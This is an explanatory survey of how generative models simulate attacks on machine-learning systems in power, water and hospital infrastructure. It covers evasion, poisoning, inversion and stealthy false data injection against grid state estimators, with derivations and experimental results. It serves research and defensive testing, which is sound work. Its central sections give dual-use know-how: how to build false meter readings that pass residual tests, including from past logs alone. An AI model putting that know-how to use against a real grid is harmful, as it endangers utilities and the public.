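# Generative models for simulating adversarial attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure

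## AI in power, water and other essential services, and how it can be attacked

Power grids, water plants, telephone networks and hospitals use machine learning to spot intruders, check sensor readings, forecast demand and read scans. Anyone who wants to disrupt such a service, or steal from it, can therefore attack the model as well as the machinery. Attackers can alter the model's inputs, corrupt the data it learns from, or extract information about that data. Very few such attacks are on record, so researchers create their own, often with a generative model, which learns the statistical patterns in a dataset and produces new examples that follow them.

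A generated attack is an attack, or the data from one, that a generative model (the generator) has produced for testing or research. The target model is the machine-learning system under attack. A recorded attack is one that real adversaries carried out and someone documented. Tests with generated attacks are useful only to the extent that the attacks resemble what adversaries would do, which is hard to check because there are so few recorded attacks for comparison.

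According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a 2001 US law defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 16 such sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, covering dams, banks and farms among others. Research on attacks produced by generative models covers a much narrower range, mostly electricity, water, network traffic and hospitals.

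### Where the models sit

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks and controllers that runs a physical process such as water treatment. Its main component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers. In a water plant, a PLC might repeatedly compare the level in a tank with two set points and start or stop the pump that fills it. Supervisory software (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from many PLCs and shows them to operators, and a database called a historian stores them. Engineers call all of this operational technology, to distinguish it from office IT. Operators usually rely on the readings rather than looking into the tank. A false reading can lead them, or the PLC itself, to overflow the tank or run a pump dry.

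CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold the process in a known safe state. One level up, models search SCADA data for early signs of failing equipment. At the level of the whole site, models predict maintenance needs from the historian's data and advise operators. Language models mostly stay in the business network, where they sometimes work on data exported from the plant. The agencies present these as examples of established and potential uses and give no figures for how widely each is used.

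Research on attacks covers a handful of these models. Intrusion detectors sort network traffic into legitimate and hostile. Anomaly detectors learn from normal operation and flag departures from it, which suits plants that have no examples of attacks. Grid operators use state estimation to calculate a grid's voltages and angles from many noisy measurements, and a residual test raises an alarm when the measurements fit the estimated state too poorly. False data injection means altering those measurements so that the operator's estimate is wrong. A well-informed attacker can sometimes do this without triggering the residual test, so researchers have proposed learned false-data detectors as a second check. Load forecasters predict demand hours or days ahead, and operators use the forecasts to schedule power stations. Energy-theft detectors look for customers whose smart-meter readings suggest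 tampering. In hospitals, models mark suspected tumours, fractures or bleeding on scans. Load forecasters and medical image readers are now ordinary commercial products, while learned false-data detectors exist mostly in research papers.

Most of the risks that CISA and its partners name don't involve an adversary. Models drift as the plant changes, operators lose the skill of running things by hand, and false alarms wear people down. An anomaly detector that checks a plant once a second and wrongly flags one normal reading in a thousand raises about 86 false alarms a day. But the agencies also warn that attackers can manipulate data, models and deployment software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures, and they ask operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

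The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the planned risk-management profile and describes a "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage of a system's life. Its examples include plant monitoring hardened against adversarial input and software agents that respond to security incidents on their own. The note does not specify any test that such a system would have to pass.

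### AI as target, tool and simulator

News reports of "AI attacks" on infrastructure often conflate three very different situations. AI is the target when someone tries to cause a utility's own model to misjudge inputs, learn the wrong things or leak information. AI is the attacker's tool when adversaries use it against equipment, which may not contain a learned model. For example, Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reported an August 2026 warning from US agencies that unidentified attackers were scouting American programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and preparing to exploit them with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring software. AI is the simulator when a researcher or operator uses a generative model to produce attacks for a test.

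A generator that a laboratory built for testing would also work for an intruder. The August warning shows that adversaries have started using AI as a tool. It is not evidence that they target AI models, and it has no bearing on whether a laboratory's generated attacks resemble theirs.

### Evasion, poisoning and model inversion

The standard vocabulary for attacks on models comes from a NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

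Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. An intruder in a utility's network might alter the timing and size of data packets until the intrusion detector classes the traffic as ordinary. Researchers report success as an evasion rate, the share of attacks that a given detector fails to flag. Much of the method comes from work on photographs, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly. Altered packets, however, must still be valid and still do the intended harm. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies in which methods designed for images, applied directly, produced infeasible examples. Sensor data have similar constraints. For example, a tank's level cannot rise while its inlet is shut and nothing else feeds it.

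Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the model learns something wrong. The NIST taxonomy gives an example from industry. A healthy plant's signals shift slowly as pumps wear and filters clog, so engineers retrain their detectors on fresh operating data. An attacker who can feed in signals during retraining may imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor. The retrained detector then accepts such readings as normal and fails to notice the real attack later. Attackers can also poison federated learning, in which several organisations train one model by sending updates to a central server, because a single compromised participant can send malicious updates.

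Model inversion, in the broad sense, means using access to a model to reconstruct information about its training data. Someone with access to a hospital's diagnostic model might recover an image resembling the scans it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as reconstructing typical members of a class, and note that inversion yields images similar in meaning to the training images but does not recover the images themselves. Models can also leak industrial data. Flow, pressure and voltage readings are normally of little interest after a few hours, but CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on them may retain their statistical patterns for much longer, along with a plant's trade secrets and patterns of activity.

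*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticizes the NIST scheme because its categories overlap, so that model poisoning has three separate identifiers. The guide sorts attacks by technique instead. Its table still matches evasion, poisoning and inversion to NIST headings with little difficulty, with inversion under "reconstruction".

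An attacker's knowledge of the target model matters as much as the attacker's actions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker has access to its outputs at most. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as measuring the worst case, and call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. In research on models that answer queries freely, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. But an anomaly detector deep inside a plant network has no public interface, and a thousand unusual inputs might trigger an alarm.

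Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers. They might hold data similar to the training set but not the model. This may be the most likely case for infrastructure. An intruder who copies a data historian's database can train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then try that attack on the real model. CISA and its partners also warn that pooling operational data for AI helps adversaries plan more precise damage.

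### How a generator learns to imitate

Most work in this area uses five families of generative model. Each learns from examples how to produce more of them, but the families differ in what training optimises, so they fail in different ways.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs two neural networks. The generator network $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial record $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a record $x$ and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them: one step adjusts $D$ to separate real from artificial more accurately, and the next adjusts $G$ to make $D$ err more often. The objective is

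$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real records a high probability, and the second is high when $D$ gives artificial records a low one. Ideally, training ends with artificial records that follow the same distribution as the real ones, and $D$ can do no better than give every record a probability of one half. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, explain that in practice training stalls if either network gets far ahead, and that a GAN may suffer mode collapse, producing a few high-scoring outputs again and again. This is a serious fault for anyone testing a detector, because a thousand generated attacks may include only three distinct ones.

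A variational autoencoder learns by compression. An encoder maps each record to a range of short codes $z$, a decoder rebuilds the record from a code, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that deviate from a simple bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$, so that after training one can draw a random code from $p(z)$ and decode it into a new record. Training is relatively straightforward, but Bauer and Bindschaedler note a persistent complaint that generated images are blurry. The equivalent in a sensor trace would be a valve that closes gradually when a real one would close abruptly.

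Normalising flows use a chain of reversible functions $f$ that carries real records onto simple noise. Because $f$ is reversible, the probability of any record has an exact formula,

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

where the determinant accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Training raises this quantity over the real data, and running $f$ backwards turns noise into new records. The exact probability is handy for a tester, who can ask how unusual a generated attack would look among normal readings. It is not a measure of realism, though: image models sometimes give a low probability to pictures that people find convincing.

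A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real record $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ grows. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to recover the noise by minimising $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a new record, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. This is slow, but training doesn't rely on competition between networks, which can fail.

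Language models treat text as a sequence of small units, or tokens, and factor its probability as $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. Training raises the probability of each actual next token across a large body of text, and developers then tune the model to follow instructions. A language model can write an attack scenario that describes who does what to which part of the plant, and in what order, while the other four families usually produce readings, traffic records or images.

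### From imitation to attack

A generator trained on normal sensor data produces more normal sensor data. To get attacks out of it, researchers often add a term to the training objective that rewards getting past the target model:

$$L = L_{\text{imitate}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{target}}$$

Here $L_{\text{imitate}}$ is the model family's own objective, written as a loss to minimise, and $L_{\text{target}}$ is small when the target model classifies the output as normal. With white-box access, training can follow the target model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would alter its classification. With black-box access, a common substitute is a second detector trained on the target's classifications. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. If it is too low, the detector catches the output; if it is too high, the output may be something no plant could emit. Researchers also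 have to hold fixed whatever makes the attack harmful. Otherwise the easiest way to evade the detector is to generate harmless data, and a high evasion rate would not show that harmful attacks can get through.

With conditioning, the researcher instead trains the generator on labelled examples, such as "denial of service" or "falsified level sensor", and then requests more of a chosen type. For a language model, the condition can simply be a prompt that describes the plant and the kind of attack. Conditioning does not require a target model, so the output is not especially likely to evade one. A conditional generator also tends to produce variations on the examples it has seen, which is more useful for adding training data on a rare class of attack than for finding the worst that could happen to a particular detector. Some designs use both methods.

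Poisoning and inversion each need their own version of the added term. In poisoning, the reward is the target model's error after training on the tainted data, so the search must include a training run and can require a lot of computation. In inversion, the generator produces plausible scans or load curves, and a search selects the ones that draw the strongest response from the target model.

### Why anyone simulates

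Recorded attacks on models are scarce in every field. The poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve a Microsoft chatbot in 2016, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. Their real-world evasion cases involve face recognition for benefit claims and a commercial detector of phishing pages. None involves a power grid or a water plant. In the phishing case, investigators found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector was uncertain about. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. If attackers on infrastructure use similarly simple methods, generators that produce carefully optimised attacks overstate the attackers' skill and may miss the techniques they use.

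Some attacks on infrastructure leave no usable trace. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that many operators cannot tell an attack from a malfunction because they never collected the data, and that AI is now moving from supporting roles into the control loop, which will make diagnosis even harder. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but incidents cannot be studied if no one logged them. Operators who do have logs have good reasons to keep them private, since process data can expose trade secrets and logic diagrams remain useful to an adversary for years. Intruders also often have no need to involve an AI model. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the devices affected in the 2026 attacks on hundreds of US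 water systems were on the open internet with default passwords or none.

Operators cannot try out attacks on a working plant. CISA and its partners tell them to test AI first on infrastructure built for testing, and to have specialists attack it regularly. The agencies also tell operators to protect their datasets from dangers that include dependence on synthetic data, a warning that applies to using generative models to simulate attacks.

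### The test systems

A few public test systems recur throughout the research, and none of them contains a recorded attack.

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built for security experiments. It treats real water in six stages. Its best-known dataset contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for eleven days. The plant ran normally for seven of those days, and researchers staged 36 attacks over the other four. Of these attacks, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage. The data reflect real physics and real damage to the process, but the researchers chose the attacks, so a generator that learns from SWaT imitates what they thought an adversary would do.

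Work on power grids relies on the IEEE 14-, 30- and 118-bus systems. A bus is a node where lines, power stations and loads meet. The three systems are based on parts of the American Midwestern grid in the early 1960s and have 20, 41 and 186 branches. They describe the network but include no stream of measurements, so researchers choose the loads, solve the power-flow equations, add random noise to get "normal" measurements and then tamper with some of them. The normal and attack data therefore rest on the same simplified assumptions, and the networks are far smaller than modern transmission grids, which have thousands of buses.

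NSL-KDD, the usual dataset for intrusion detectors, was published in 2009, but its traffic comes from a simulated US Air Force network of 1998. It is a cleaned-up version of the data from a 1999 competition, without the many duplicate records that had let classifiers score well by learning the most common attacks. It has about 126,000 training records and 22,500 test records, each describing one connection by 41 features. The attacks fall into four classes: denial of service, probing, unauthorised remote access and seizure of administrator rights. The test set includes types of attack absent from the training set, which makes it harder. NSL-KDD has no industrial control traffic, so a high evasion rate on it is evidence about intrusion detectors for 1990s office networks, but only weak evidence about a detector in a water plant.

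## Theory: when false data can pass as genuine

If an attacker falsifies one meter reading on a power grid, it usually conflicts with readings from other meters, and the residual test checks for such conflicts. But some combinations of false readings create no conflict, and a formula describes these combinations. Developers of grid-attack generators can check their output against that formula. Most other types of infrastructure have no equally exact standard.

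### State estimation and the residual test

The voltage at every bus of an alternating-current grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Power flows along a line mainly because the voltage at one end runs slightly ahead of the voltage at the other, and engineers express that lead as an angle. The voltage and angle at every bus are enough to calculate every flow, so together they make up the grid's state, $x$. Conventional meters measure voltages, flows, and the power entering or leaving each bus, all with small errors. They do not measure angles, so the control centre has to estimate the state from the meter readings, $z$.

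The simplest way to do so is the DC model, which describes an alternating-current grid despite its name. It treats all voltages as equal in size, ignores losses, and makes the flow on a line proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. The readings are then

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $e$ holds the meters' errors and the matrix $H$ depends on the grid's wiring and the properties of its lines. There are $m$ readings and fewer unknowns, $n$, so normally no state fits all the readings exactly. The estimator picks the state with the smallest weighted squared error,

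$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

where $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The part of the readings that this state cannot explain, $z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual. The test squares each entry, divides it by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of that meter's error, and adds them up:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{(z_i - (H\hat{x})_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody has tampered with the readings, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, one for each spare reading. The operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the value that $J$ exceeds that often by chance. For example, with 72 readings and 27 unknowns, $J$ averages 45, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 70. An estimator that ran once a minute would then raise about 14 false alarms a day, which is one reason not to set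 the threshold much lower. A second common test compares the largest single residual, suitably scaled, with a limit, so it also identifies a suspect meter.

### The stealth condition

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered an attacker who adds a vector $c$ to the readings. Suppose that $c = H\delta$ for some $\delta$. The estimator then returns

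$$(H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W (z + H\delta) = \hat{x} + \delta$$

and the new residual is

$$z + H\delta - H(\hat{x} + \delta) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate is wrong by exactly $\delta$, yet the residual is the same as before the attack, because a grid in the state $x + \delta$ would have produced these readings, errors included. Every test that uses only the residual therefore gives the same result as before. The algebra does not limit the size of $\delta$.

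Few attackers could alter every meter. In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than $m-n$ meters can always find a stealthy vector. Such a vector has to satisfy $m-n$ independent equations, which always have a nonzero solution when the attacker can adjust more than $m-n$ readings. Often far fewer meters are enough, because each state variable affects only the readings near its bus. In a 300-bus test system with 1,122 meters, ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. An attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance for noise, since $c$ only has to be close enough to $H\delta$ to keep the residual under the threshold.

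*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies directions in which $H\delta$ is almost zero although $\delta$ is not. False data of this kind can be small enough to pass as ordinary meter noise and still change the estimate by a large amount.

### A grid with three meters

In a network of three buses joined in a triangle, one bus serves as the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. If all three lines are alike and the units are convenient, meters on the lines read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. With perfect meters, a true state of (2, 1) gives the readings (2, 1, 1). The one spare reading gives one consistency rule, which is that the first reading minus the second must equal the third.

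| Added to the readings | Estimated state | Residual energy (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (2.5, 1) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (2.33, 1.17) | 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (2.33, 1.17) | 0 |

The vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) equals $H\delta$ with $\delta = (0.5, 0)$, so it satisfies the rule and leaves no residual. Changing the first meter alone breaks the rule by 0.5, and the estimator spreads the discrepancy over all three meters. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would detect this change about 82% of the time if the meters had a standard error of 0.1, but only about 30% of the time if the standard error were 0.2. In both cases, the stealthy vector raises an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as unaltered readings.

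The last row of the table shows how a physics constraint changes a generator's output. Suppose the generator proposes (0.5, 0, 0), and a final step replaces it with the nearest vector that obeys the rule, (1/3, 1/6, 1/6). The replacement has exactly the same effect on the estimate but removes the residual. However, the attacker now has to falsify three meters instead of one. A generator that enforces the physics but ignores which meters an attacker can reach may therefore produce attacks that nobody could carry out.

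### The nonlinear model

Control centres typically run their estimators on the full AC equations, $z = h(x) + e$, in which flow depends on the sine of the angle difference and on the voltages at both ends. The DC model replaces the sine with the angle itself, an approximation that is off by less than 0.1% at 4 degrees but by nearly 5% at 30 degrees. An attack vector computed from the DC model therefore only approximates the readings of a possible grid, and the mismatch grows faster than the attack does. The DC model also omits the limit on the power a line can carry, which arises because the sine never exceeds one.

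An attacker who knows the full equations can add $h(x+\delta) - h(x)$ instead. The attacker needs a good estimate of the current state as well as the wiring, because the false readings needed to produce the same $\delta$ change from hour to hour. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated such an attacker on the 14-bus system in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. The attack moved the estimated angle at the target bus by 4 degrees, and $J$ averaged 43.6 both with and without it.

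The cruder linear recipe can also deceive a nonlinear estimator. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested it on real control-centre software with a virtual network of 27 buses. They targeted the reading for one line with a nominal flow of 260 MW. When they changed that reading alone, the software flagged and discarded it once the error passed 30 MW. When they changed seven readings together, according to the linear formula, the software raised no bad-data alarm for errors of up to 150 MW. At 150 MW, the estimator reported a flow of 137 MW when the true flow was about 15 MW in the opposite direction. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to reach a solution, which an operator would presumably notice.

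Teixeira and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a complete map of the network. Incomplete knowledge weakens an attack more than the linear approximation does. In simulations by Hoque and colleagues, attacks designed on the DC model passed the AC test only when the attacker knew about half of the topology or more. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

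The AC model also makes it harder for generative models to produce false data that passes as genuine. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the residual as the squared distance from the readings to the curved surface formed by all physically valid readings. An ordinary autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild genuine readings, can do this perfectly and still produce readings off the surface when someone alters the compressed code. In their example, the valid readings are the squares of real numbers. The encoder takes a cube root and the decoder cubes the result, which reproduces every square exactly. But if the code is changed to a negative number, the decoder returns a negative number, which is not a square. This can happen because training constrained the decoder only at codes that came from valid data.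 To address this, Xiao and Weng build the sines, cosines and voltage products of the power-flow equations into the decoder. They prove that the output then stays close enough to the surface to pass, but only if the network reconstructs its training data perfectly, which real training does not achieve.

False readings that pass the residual test and are physically possible can still be unusual enough to detect. Loads across a grid tend to rise and fall together, and Hoque and colleagues found that six patterns captured most of the normal variation in the 27 state variables of their 14-bus grid. A check on the distance from those patterns caught all 50 attacks in which the false angle grew by only 0.02 degrees per step, while a check against short-term forecasts caught 10% of them. On a 118-bus grid, the distance check caught 48% of attacks at that pace. An attacker could stay closer to the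 usual patterns by coordinating changes at several buses.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes an attacker who can already write false values into the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, since many meters are in protected substations. The seven readings in the control-centre experiment came from five substations. One unit usually gathers all the readings of a substation, so the attacker would need to take over five such units or intercept the data in transit. Teixeira and colleagues concede that someone with these resources could most likely do worse things to a grid than falsify its measurements. This is a serious objection to treating false data injection as a leading threat, though it is weaker when the intruder has reached the communication links or the database but cannot operate the breakers.

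The attacker must also know something about $H$. Maintenance and faults often change the wiring, and normally only the control centre knows the current layout, but an attacker can avoid detection without the matrix itself. In the three-meter grid, every set of genuine readings obeys the same rule, so anyone with a log of past readings could discover it without seeing a wiring diagram. Researchers do the same for large grids by extracting the main directions of variation from historical data. This yields vectors that pass the test, although without $H$ the attacker can't tell exactly what error each one will cause in the estimated state. Li and colleagues expect such attacks to work less well when the log is short or inaccurate, covers only some of the meters, or predates a change in the grid.

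Finally, a wrong estimate causes harm only if a person or a program acts on it, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. In the control-centre experiment, the software's warnings about what would happen if a component failed rose from 2 to 27 as the false reading grew. The algebra does not show whether those warnings would have led an operator to make a needless and costly correction or to phone the substation.

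### Feature space and problem space

Intrusion detectors and water plants have no equation as convenient as $z = Hx$, but there too an attacker may be unable to produce the data that would fool a model. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in general terms, using malicious software as its main case. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs or network connections. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $o$ into numbers $\varphi(o)$, and in most fields nobody can invert it.

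Suppose an intrusion detector receives the number of packets in a connection, their average size and their total size. A generator that works directly on these numbers may produce a connection of 10 packets averaging 100 bytes, with a total of 500 bytes, that the detector classifies as harmless. No real connection can have those features, because 10 such packets total 1,000 bytes. Similarly, if a tank with a floor area of two square metres gains 0.1 cubic metres of water a minute, its level rises by 5 centimetres a minute, so a trace that shows a rise of 20 centimetres a minute matches no possible state of that plant.

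Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack in the problem space:

- The attacker has the means to make the change. An intruder chooses which packets to send but not what the server replies.
- The altered object still does what the attacker wants.
- A person who inspects it finds it plausible.
- It survives any processing outside the model, such as noise filters or range checks.

An attacker who controls a level sensor can report any level, even a physically impossible one, but physics limits which reports look plausible next to the other sensors' readings. If the attacker instead opens a valve, the water follows physical laws and every uncompromised sensor reflects the result.

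Meeting the conditions usually alters features that the attacker had no wish to touch. If $v$ is the change that would fool the model, the real altered object $o'$ has the features

$$\varphi(o') = \varphi(o) + v + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the side effect. In the three-meter grid, $v$ was (0.5, 0, 0), and the step that restored consistency added $\eta = (-1/6, 1/6, 1/6)$. There a line of algebra gives the side effect. For software, Pierazzi and colleagues argue, it is generally infeasible to compute in advance and may help or hinder the evasion, so the attacker has to search by trial.

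They also prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for one in problem space. It is sufficient when the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of an image. A high evasion rate measured only on feature vectors therefore does not establish that a real attack exists.

Detectors can still fail when an attack has to work in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, automatically producing thousands of working apps that evaded a leading malware classifier. Each took a few minutes to make. On the grid, Hoque and colleagues first edited a detector's input features freely, which cut its F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) from 0.96 to 0.34. They treat this result as a bound, because no grid could produce such data. In a separate simulation,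 they allowed only vectors of the form $H\delta$, and the detector still caught just 26% of the attacks after an optimised search.

### What a generator can learn from known attacks

Training a generator on attacks that have already worked may help with feasibility, but it steers the generator away from kinds of attack missing from the collection. Many generators learn by raising the average of $\log p(x)$ over their training examples, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to example $x$. Missing kinds of attack contribute nothing to this average. Because the probabilities must add up to one, assigning any probability to them leaves less for the kinds in the collection, which lowers the average. A GAN has a similar limitation because its discriminator learns to reject whatever does not resemble the collection.

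A generative model does assign some probability to attacks unlike its training examples. But Bauer and Bindschaedler point out that countless distributions are compatible with any training set, so a model's behaviour away from its examples depends on the assumptions in its design. That behaviour carries no information about what adversaries would do. Most of the output will be variants of known attacks, such as the same falsification on another sensor, a larger offset, a later start, or a blend of two attacks. A faithful generator trained on the staged attacks in the SWaT dataset would mostly produce single-point attacks, because most of the attacks in the dataset are single-point.

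If such a generator produces 10,000 attacks and none is a coordinated falsification of several meters, one can conclude with 95% confidence that such attacks make up less than about 0.03% of its output. This figure describes only the generator and is not evidence that adversaries avoid coordinated attacks or that a detector would catch one.

Collections of recorded attacks have a further bias because they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. False data that satisfy $c = H\delta$ trigger no residual alarm, so people compiling an archive may well label them as normal operation, and a model trained on that archive would then learn to treat them as normal. Liu and colleagues found this class of attack without examples by deriving it from the estimator's equations.

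Rewarding a generator for evading a particular detector can lead it to produce attacks unlike its training examples, although the imitation term in its objective still favors attacks that resemble them. The search also follows the weaknesses of that one detector. If it finds a feasible attack that evades the detector, the detector has a real weakness, but if it finds none, the detector may still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that were absent from the examples and that the search never reached.

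## Experiments on power-grid data

False data of the form $H\delta$ leave the residual unchanged, so a generator that produces them only reproduces a known algebraic result. Researchers have gone further by adding a second detector, limiting which meters the attacker can alter, or withholding the matrix $H$. Almost all of these experiments used simulated grids.

### From solved examples to diffusion models

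*iAttackGen* (Shahriar, Khalil and colleagues, 2021), an early attack generator, used a constraint solver to derive 120 attacks on the 30-bus system and prove them stealthy. Each attack was a list of changes to 112 readings at no more than five substations. Solvers become very slow on large grids, so the team trained a GAN on the 120 examples to produce more of them quickly. A conditional version also took a list of the meters or substations that the attacker controlled.

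The raw output rarely passed the residual test. Shahriar and colleagues therefore replaced each generated vector $a$ with the nearest vector of the form $H\delta$,

$$a' = H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top a$$

and every corrected vector passed. So did corrected vectors from a random number generator. The correction turns any input into stealthy false data, so the perfect score is no evidence that the GAN had learned anything.

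The GAN did help when the attacker could alter only a few meters. The team set the smallest changes in each vector to zero and repeated the correction, up to five times. In one 14-bus example, this cut the number of altered meters from 28 to 7 while reducing the overall size of the attack by only 4%. When most changes were set to zero, many of the GAN's vectors stayed stealthy, while almost no random ones did. The conditional versions succeeded up to about 55% of the time when given a list of meters and 75% when given a list of substations.

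A few years later, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to generate attacks in *False data injection attack sample generation using an adversarial attention-diffusion model*. They knew of no earlier use of one for this purpose. Their method gradually adds both noise and an attack vector to simulated readings. A GAN with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the most relevant readings, then predicts the noise to remove at each step. They wanted more training examples for detectors, and reported that their attacks evaded detection better than those from earlier methods on grids of 14, 39 and 118 buses.

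Nawaz, Akhtar and colleagues compared three GANs that learn from historical readings alone in *Generative Adversarial Networks-based False Data Injection* (2025). The most successful GAN was conditioned on the time of day, so its false readings matched the usual demand at that hour. The team also criticised how earlier studies tested attacks. Many attacks had faced lenient detection thresholds, and many studies had trained the attacker and the defender on the same data, although real adversaries and operators cannot see each other's data.

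### Twenty generators on three grids

*GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compares 20 generators on the same tests. Razzaque and Hira built ten architectures from autoencoders, GANs, normalising flows, diffusion models and combinations of these, each with and without a physics constraint. They split the data by time, using the first 60% to train the generators, the next 20% for the detectors and the last 20% for evaluation. A random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring snapshots in different sets and inflated the results.

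Two detectors, the residual test and an LSTM autoencoder, checked the output on every grid. An LSTM autoencoder is a neural network with a memory of earlier readings. It learns to compress and rebuild normal sequences, and flags any sequence it rebuilds badly. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal readings.

| Simulated grid | Readings per snapshot | Snapshots | Evasion of residual test | Evasion of LSTM autoencoder |
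|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus DC | 54 | 2,000 | 86.6–100% | 0–7.4% |
| 30-bus DC | 71 | 2,000 | 1.6–100% | 0% |
| 14-bus AC | 68 | 35,130 | 100% | 23.6–93.5% |

On the 14-bus DC grid, 17 of the 20 generators passed the residual test every time, but the LSTM autoencoder caught every attack from 19 of the 20. The exception was the unconstrained diffusion model, which got 7.4% of its attacks past the LSTM autoencoder but had the lowest pass rate on the residual test. On the AC grid, by contrast, the LSTM autoencoder flagged 6.5% of the attacks from the best generators, only slightly more than the 5% of normal readings it flagged by mistake.

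A sequence detector can catch stealthy data that the residual test misses, because the residual test examines one snapshot at a time. In the three-meter grid described earlier, the readings (2, 1, 1) and (2.5, 1, 1.5) are both consistent. An attack that alternated between them at every snapshot would never raise the residual, but the implied loads would jump back and forth in a way that real demand does not.

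It is less clear why the LSTM autoencoder did so well on two grids and so badly on the third. Razzaque and Hira attribute its perfect record on the 30-bus grid to temporal patterns it had learned and to distinctive correlations among that grid's readings, but they do not explain its poor performance on the AC grid. The larger dataset there may have helped the generators, but it should have helped the detector too. Because the three grids differ in size, type of reading and amount of data, the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

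Changing the detector also changed which generators did best. On the 14-bus DC grid, Razzaque and Hira tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that become isolated after only a few splits. The four generators whose output least resembled the reference attacks evaded it 39% to 49% of the time, more than any of the others, but the LSTM autoencoder caught everything those four produced.

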